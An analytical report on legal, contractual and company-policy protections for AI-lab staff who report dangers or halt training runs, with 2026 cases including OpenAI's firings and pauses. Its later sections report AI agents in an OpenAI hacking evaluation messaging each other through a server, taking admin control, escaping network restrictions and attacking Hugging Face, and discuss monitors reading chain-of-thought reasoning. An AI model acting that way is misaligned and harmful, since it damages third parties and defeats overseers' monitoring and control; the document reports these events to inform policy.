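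Even under a clear framework, this right wouldn't allow an engineer to stop her colleagues' work, because a right to refuse covers only her own part. She could argue that the company was legally required to suspend the run and that she only carried out its duty. But SB 53 places that duty on the company and gives the Attorney General the power to enforce it, so a court could easily decide that an employee had no right to enforce it herself.

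A company could solve this by naming in its framework the people who may stop a run and promising not to punish them for a false alarm. Punishing the engineer would then breach the framework and expose the company to the $1 million penalty. She still couldn't sue for that breach directly, but she could report it, and if the company retaliated further because of her report, she would have a claim.

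### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York protects refusals better than California does. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers an employee who objects to, or refuses to take part in, a practice that she reasonably believes is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York who refused to restart the run could base her claim on the danger to the public, without pointing to a promise in the company's framework. A false alarm wouldn't necessarily defeat her claim. The law also protects reporting and, as LawAI notes, covers contractors.

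Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they describe New York as the exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. It protects an employee's refusal to take part in an activity only if the activity would break the law, but a good-faith belief that it would is enough. That wording would remove the main weakness in the Californian argument.

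These are general employment laws, but both states also have laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As such laws turn safety promises into legal duties, they should widen the range of orders that an employee can refuse as unlawful.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees and, according to LawAI, also protects family members. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. The directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, including when there is reason to believe that a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest.

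An engineer at a European developer could therefore take an emergency to the press, whereas SB 53 would require her to report it only to the company or the authorities. But her report has to concern an actual or likely breach of the AI Act, and the EU whistleblower directive protects only the disclosure. To be protected for halting work, she would have to rely on the 1989 directive on safety at work.

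### The bills in Congress

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company, not only frontier developers. They could report to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. The bill would also forbid blacklisting, so it could help an engineer whose old employer warns others against hiring her.

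The bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, and reports of "AI violations". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims.

Sayidali and colleagues regard this as the strongest of the current proposals, and describe it as protecting employees who disclose such a danger. The proposal's wording is slightly narrower, because the employee has to report somebody's failure to respond to the danger. When the engineer emails her director at 2 a.m., he hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so her company could argue that she reported a danger but no violation. She would have a stronger case if he had already told her to ignore the alerts.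 Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The bill doesn't mention refusing or stopping work. It protects lawful acts done "in providing information" or in assisting an investigation. An employee who stops a run also informs colleagues that something is wrong, but that isn't the main purpose of stopping it, and a court would have to read the bill's words very broadly to include it.

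In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for adding contractors, though the 2025 bill already covered them.

A third proposal was part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft had its own whistleblower protections, but they are less enthusiastic about these than about Grassley's.

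| Law or proposal | Report | Refusal | Halt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees: catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act | No | No | In force |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees: any suspected violation of law | Yes, if taking part would break the law | No | In force |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific public danger | Yes, on the same grounds | No | In force |
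| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific danger | Yes, for a suspected violation | No | In force |
| EU, AI Act Article 87 with Directive 2019/1937 | Actual or likely breach of the AI Act | No | No | In force |
| S.1792 | Security lapse, violation of federal law, or failure to respond to a danger | No | No | Pending |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly identical to S.1792 | None in S.1792 | None in S.1792 | Defence bill unfinished |
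| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, according to Sayidali and colleagues | None that they describe | None that they describe | Split into separate bills |

The table leaves out general safety laws, such as the OSHA regulation on refusing work.

### Which of the bills could still pass

Grassley tried to speed up S.1792 in late September by asking for unanimous consent, under which the Senate can pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

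The defence bill offers a faster route, but Congress hadn't agreed on a final version by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on AI chip exports to the bill, following a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. A whistleblower amendment has to compete with that push for attention.

Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft after releasing it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that most of the package had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review.

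Senators were also discussing a bill that would have let the government block unsafe AI models. The draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

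Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. It also sees bipartisan support for ideas such as mandatory kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. A kill-switch law would ensure that somebody could stop a model, but it would help the engineer only if it also settled who may use the switch and what happens to a person who uses it by mistake.

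### If federal law overrides the states

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, so some government work may already fall outside it.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal government would take over the area covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

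Section 9(b) might leave SB 53's ban on retaliation in place, because the ban concerns employment, not transparency. But section 9(b) could remove much of what the ban protects. If California could no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks, employees could no longer report a breach of a framework as a violation of state law, and the argument that section 1102.5(c) protects a refusal would fail too. That argument would survive if Congress required developers to follow their risk plans, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, but not if Congress only required them to write the plans.

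The White House has already helped stop one state from adding protections. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had passed it without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

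## Contracts, equity and company policies at AI developers

No AI statute protects employees who stop a training run, so they depend largely on what their employer has promised them and what they have signed. AI developers pay staff partly in shares that employees forfeit if they leave too early, and many limit what employees may say about the company. These terms make dismissal more expensive for someone who stops a run, though they don't forbid stopping one.

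### Equity and vesting

Vesting is how an employee gradually comes to own the shares her employer has granted her. Suppose the engineer's company granted her 48,000 shares when she joined, and 1,000 of them vest each month for four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps 18,000 shares and forfeits the other 30,000. At $25 a share, the grant was originally worth $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year on top of her $400,000 salary. The faster the company grows, the more she loses by leaving early. If the share price has risen to $130 when she is dismissed, the shares she forfeits are worth $3.9 million.

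The size of this invented grant is not unusual. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in shares, before any rise in their price. Staff can sell their shares only at certain times, so an employee with valuable shares may still struggle to pay a lawyer.

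It is unclear how much of this she could recover in court. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost equity in employment disputes but have also called such damages speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues think this uncertainty especially deters senior staff, who are often best placed to notice a danger and have the most equity to lose.

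### Promises not to speak

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and contains no secrets. AI developers have a good reason to use non-disclosure agreements, because a rival could copy their training methods. The Information reported that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the risk to trade secrets when they lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers. Non-disparagement terms are harder to justify in this way because they protect a company's reputation.

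Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could both hurt an engineer who stops an operation over a false alarm. If people at other companies hear that she panicked over a mislabelled server, she can't defend herself by describing what the alerts showed, which is confidential, or by saying that her managers had neglected the monitoring tools, which is disparaging. The agreements also make it harder for her to go to the press, and publicity has sometimes helped AI staff more than the law has.

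A statute can make such an agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but an employee who isn't sure of her rights may keep quiet anyway. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to forbid employers from imposing terms that could discourage protected reports. They base this on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the commission, whether or not the action stops anyone.

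### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Employees normally keep vested shares when they leave, so the company was threatening to take away pay they had already earned. Under such a policy, the example engineer would have lost her $3.9 million of unvested shares on dismissal, and then had to choose between keeping her $2.34 million of vested shares and being free to criticise the company.

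Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology he had helped to build. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later dropped the requirement, so he did not lose the equity.

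Kokotajlo hadn't stopped an operation, and he was defending a right to speak, which journalists had their own reasons to care about. An engineer who cost her company $3 million by stopping an operation over a mislabelled server might get less sympathy from the press. Her company would also have a reason to dismiss her other than silencing her.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of lawbreaking but not of risks that were not yet illegal. SB 53 has since addressed part of the second complaint in California. Neither complaint dealt with stopping work.

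The dispute over criticism of OpenAI then widened to include contact with regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in July 2024 insiders warned that the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. According to the introduction to its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line that April. In October it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

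These changes made it safer for OpenAI staff to speak after leaving, but employees normally still forfeit their unvested equity if the company dismisses them.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later, a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in Britain. On October 21, 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the clause the same day, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He objected that it made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He said he had raised this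 formally with the company in September and that nothing had changed.

Liguori's interview prompted current staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On October 30, a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. On November 3, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires.

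Google did not change existing contracts or say whether it would. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff wanted the clause removed from those contracts too. An executive's assurance offers some protection, but future managers could reverse it more easily than they could change a signed contract. New hires also still may not disparage Google while they work there.

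Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and her employer, including such a clause, void to the extent that it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety.

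If the example engineer worked in London and told a regulator that a model seemed to be interfering with a hospital's servers, the clause probably couldn't stop her. If she told a newspaper only that her managers were careless, she would be giving an opinion rather than disclosing information, so the clause might still apply. Criticism of military contracts could be either opinion or disclosure, depending on the facts she revealed. Section 43J would not help her with the halt itself, because it deals only with agreements that restrict disclosures.

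One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought it would still intimidate people. That seems right, because an employee who reads only her contract won't find section 43J in it. Google could easily fix this by adding an exception to every existing contract, in words that staff can understand without a lawyer.

### What the companies' policies protect

A company's own policy can cover people and dangers that the law leaves out. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on January 12, applies to employees, interns, agents and contractors. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society, even if the employee doesn't foresee 50 victims. Employees can tell an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

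OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, help others to do so, take part in an investigation or refuse "to participate in misconduct". The engineer's 2 a.m. email would fit this policy well. Misconduct includes intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies, so the policy should also protect an engineer who refused to restart a run when doing so would breach them.

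The policy doesn't mention stopping a run. Its examples of misconduct include improper access to systems and bypassing access controls, so a manager could accuse her of misconduct if she used an account that wasn't meant for shutdowns. The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who gave her a poor rating for overreacting might argue that the policy allowed it.

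OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with relevant experts and can pass them to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The review aims only to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy states that it is not a formal investigation. If the director knew about the alerts and still wanted to restart the run, the team could close the matter without deciding whether the engineer had been right to stop it.

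Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI considered a first among frontier developers.

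An employee can report a company for breaking a promise only if the company still makes that promise. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause development. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse that change and finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

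By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. The table combines these accounts with scores from Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which rated coverage as high as 10.

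| Company | Public policy | Who is covered | Who reviews reports | Does it protect a good-faith halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Employees, contractors and others working for the company | Compliance team with relevant experts | Not mentioned, though some refusals are protected |
| Anthropic | Partial, published December 2025 | Staff and board members, and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | None in AIWI's account |
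| Google DeepMind | None or fragments in January 2026 | Broad (Google scored 10) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | None or fragments in January 2026 | Narrow (scored 2) | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | None in January 2026 | Narrow (scored 2) | Unclear | Unclear |

The scores date from November 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their current policies. Google had the highest overall average at 4.9, followed by OpenAI at 4.8, Anthropic at 4.7, Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0. Google's lead is too small to mean much, and the company scored only 2 for making its policy accessible. The institute gave Meta 8 for accessibility, so it evidently found more of Meta's rules publicly available than AIWI did.

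A good policy also does little to protect employees if the company's conduct contradicts it. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites a Guardian report that Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote an exposé of Meta, faced bankruptcy after a ban on criticising the company. A Meta engineer is likely to learn more about the risks of speaking out from her case than from the policy.

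Even OpenAI's detailed policy may not give an employee anything to enforce in court. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate creates no legal right unless the company makes it binding, and that American employment contracts usually let the employer dismiss employees at will. OpenAI's policy also has no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, and its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote both the analysis by Gitau and colleagues and the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the three sources are not independent. But readers can check this point in the policy itself, which provides for disciplining retaliators and doesn't offer the victim compensation or her job back.

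AIWI also cites research finding that over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Because most people report internally first, this figure does not by itself show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting.

The engineer also needs to know who has the company's approval to stop a run. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If a company's official safety body may be unable to stop a model, a night-shift engineer has little reason to assume that managers will accept her decision to stop one.

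### The engineer's expected loss

An employee can estimate what a halt would cost her on average:

chance of dismissal × (loss − chance of recovery × amount recovered)

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will dismiss her for stopping the run. Dismissal would cost her the $600,000 in lost pay from the earlier example and $3.9 million in unvested shares, or $4.5 million in total. She has a 25 percent chance of winning or settling a claim, close to the share of OSHA's docketed cases that end in the employee's favour. If she succeeds, she recovers $1 million, which covers her lost pay and a small part of the shares.

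On average, the halt therefore costs her 10% × ($4.5 million − 25% × $1 million), or $425,000, more than a year's salary. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Change | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $425,000 |
| Her chance of recovery doubles to 50 percent | $400,000 |
| She can recover her whole loss if she wins | $337,500 |
| She can recover twice her whole loss if she wins | $225,000 |
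| The chance of dismissal falls to 2 percent | $85,000 |

Doubling the employee's chance of winning in court lowers her expected loss by only $25,000, about as much as reducing her chance of dismissal from 10 percent to 9.4 percent. She is much better off if the company never dismisses her, because a court can help her only if she is dismissed, she wins and the award covers what she lost.

The fourth row follows a proposal by Gitau and colleagues, who want the federal bill's double back pay to explicitly include equity. They argue that larger awards would also deter retaliation, making dismissal less likely. They point out that a payout of $600,000 hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But the engineer's doubled award of $9 million would be only 0.15 percent of that amount, so it might not deter such a company much either.

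A company could reduce her loss more reliably by promising in her contract that all her shares will vest at once if it dismisses her within a year of a good-faith halt. She would then stand to lose only $600,000 in pay, and with a 25 percent chance of recovering it, her expected loss would fall to $45,000. Dismissing her would also cost the company more. An engineer who expected to lose her job anyway might stop a run just to claim the shares, so someone independent would have to decide whether she had acted in good faith.

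The formula leaves out some of the losses that matter most to employees. The $600,000 figure is based on her finding another job after a year, but her reputation could keep her from ever working at a frontier developer again. The average also doesn't show how uneven the risk is. She has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing and a 7.5 percent chance of losing $4.5 million with no compensation, and many people would pay a lot to avoid that gamble.

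For employees on visas, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues note that many staff at frontier developers hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. Losing that sponsorship could uproot an employee's family and undo years of progress towards permanent residence. Damages awarded years later wouldn't repair this, so Gitau and colleagues propose letting a whistleblower stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending.

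The formula also leaves out any wish to prevent harm, which would make her more willing to stop the operation. With a one in five chance that the danger is real, an expected loss of $425,000 is worth accepting if stopping a real escape matters to her at least as much as $2.125 million. That sum is slightly more than Kokotajlo risked for the right to speak. If she put the chance at one in twenty, stopping the escape would have to matter to her at least as much as $8.5 million.

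## AI staff who objected, and who ordered the pauses of 2026

The engineer's 10 percent chance of dismissal was an invented figure, and no AI developer has published data that could replace it. The nearest substitute is a handful of public cases from 2026 in which staff objected to their employers' actions or the employers themselves paused work. The staff reported dangers, argued for a slowdown or resigned, but none of them seems to have stopped a run.

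### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Common Dreams, one of the reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

All three had argued for keeping the reasoning of AI models readable. Many models write out their working on a scratchpad, called a chain of thought, which monitors can check for signs of deception or sabotage. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a longer Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that over the summer some AI staff discussed designs that would reason for longer and write less down. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the scratchpad from people. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member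 and a senior executive.

Korbak's job also included dealing with outsiders. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, conduct a limited inquiry, and Korbak was the main technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

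On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several people, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

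The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Their accounts of what managers told them differ:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
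| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said the breach went further than the researchers' own account, but did not describe the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company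 had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three deny sharing any outside the company.

Neither side disputes that the researchers had openly raised safety concerns, that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that some of the Signal messages were deleted automatically. OpenAI also says it agrees with the recommendations the researchers made in an open letter after their dismissal, including outside safety assessors and readable reasoning. The two sides disagree about whether the three researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and about why they were dismissed.

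The public evidence on motive fits several explanations. OpenAI may have punished three critics, or it may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing more secrets. Balesni suggested another possibility in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, where he says part of him wishes it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

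In OpenAI's favour, the company had tolerated a lot of public criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Employers also often keep personnel matters private. However, all three worked on the kind of oversight that could slow the company down, and OpenAI's comment about the email account leaves Wang's dismissal largely unexplained. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned. If some of them had also used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, there would be a stronger case that the messages were a pretext.

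OpenAI had also dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a product launch. The order of events doesn't establish the motive there either, because someone who opposes a launch may also break a rule, and an employer may use a broken rule as an excuse. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post by thezvi that is sceptical of the company, adds the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Repeated disputes of this kind are a fair reason to press OpenAI for an explanation, but they can't show what happened in any one case.

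### Inquiries and legal claims since October

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13 but couldn't compel an answer. Democrats will control House committees from January and could then issue subpoenas.

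California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The claim is about danger to the public, but examining that culture in court could reveal how managers treated staff who raised concerns.

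The three researchers don't appear to have sued or settled, though they could have complained to an agency without announcing it. If they worked in California, they have until autumn 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. It is unclear whether that law protects what they did, because it covers reports of broken laws and they were mostly arguing about how the industry should design its models. SB 53 might cover what Balesni told a senior executive, if he reasonably believed that OpenAI's activities posed a catastrophic danger. It wouldn't cover his conversations with Greenblatt, because it doesn't protect reports to outside researchers.

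### Looking for a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing something they are allowed to do because they have seen what happened to somebody else. At OpenAI, it would mean staff raising fewer concerns, giving outside assessors more guarded answers, or asking permission for conversations they used to have freely.

The evidence for this so far is nearly all testimony. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is probably well placed to know, but his account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute. As thezvi noted, people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice or not knowing enough to comment.

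A better test would compare OpenAI with its rivals before and after October. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed they made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at frontier developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI employees supplied 30 percent of those signatures but only 15 percent on a similar petition next year, while the number of signers at other companies stayed the same. That would suggest something had changed at OpenAI in particular. If signatures fell everywhere, people might be tired of petitions.

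OpenAI could also count the concerns that staff raise through its internal reporting line, as Denmark's aviation regulator counted error reports. But a fall in the number of concerns would be hard to interpret. According to the House Democrats' letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so staff may have had fewer dangers to report that autumn.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

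Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company instead of trying to stop its work from inside. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a turning point, and he resigned publicly days later, on September 8. In an interview carried by The Irish Times, he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped".

A halt probably would not have addressed his concerns. He thought AI companies were developing models faster than they could control them, and no single shutdown command would have changed that. Resigning also requires no permission or special computer access, and no investigation can show two days later that it was a false alarm.

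Coxon gave up his job and his influence inside Anthropic. An employee who resigns normally loses her unvested shares, as she would if she were dismissed. The example engineer would certainly lose $3.9 million by resigning, about nine times the $425,000 that she could expect to lose on average by stopping the run. Stopping the run may still feel like the harder form of protest, because she would have to justify the company's loss with evidence from one night, whereas if she resigned she could choose when to leave and explain her reasons in her own words.

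Coxon's resignation encouraged others to speak. An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman quickly agreed.

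It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many researchers, more than a thousand staff had signed the petition in July, and OpenAI had paused some training before he left. As a safety measure, resignation also has the drawback of leaving one fewer worried person in a position to stop a run.

### The alert that did not stop a test

The closest real parallel to the engineer's night happened at OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the people on duty let the work continue. They were using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

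OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that one of its teams had already seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a software server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

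OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain their advice. They may have feared blame, or they may have made an honest mistake. During a test in which models are supposed to hack, activity that looks like hacking may seem like a sign that the test is working.

Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents made the software server unavailable. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The interruption didn't prevent the attack because the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

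The engineer's calculation assumed that stopping the run would prevent all the damage from a real escape. If investigators have only an even chance of finding the real problem before the run restarts, an escape would have to do more than $30 million of damage, rather than $15 million, to justify her $3 million halt.

According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two other employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees left the decision to management, and the tests continued.

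### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped or paused work several times between July and September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the longer training pauses, and the company later gave the date it restarted its largest run. OpenAI attributed these decisions to itself and didn't name the people who made them.

| Work stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
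|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations, early July | A server failure and a monitoring alert | Until July 7 |
| ExploitGym, July 20 | A monitoring alert on July 19 | No end date in OpenAI's account of its response |
| All training and use of the research model mainly behind the attack, July 25 | The investigation that followed | No end date in the same account |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks |
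| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same concerns | Until August 28 |
| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, September | An agent that got past network restrictions | Still in force on October 29, according to the House Democrats' letter |

An OpenAI agent triggered the September pause by querying an outside chatbot during a training run on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run before announcing the wider pause.

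Automated monitoring raised the alerts that led to the stoppages in early July and on July 20. People whose rank is unclear then had to interpret them. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of software processes that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Some responders may have been ordinary engineers acting on their own judgement, but OpenAI doesn't state in its account whether they needed approval, or who ordered the end of the evaluations. The account therefore doesn't establish whether anyone below management stopped a run on their own authority.

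The training pauses look more like management decisions. They covered whole categories of work, and OpenAI described them as a temporary slowdown in scaling up its models. The company also told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But an executive who announces a pause may be acting on a junior employee's warning, and the announcements don't show whether that happened.

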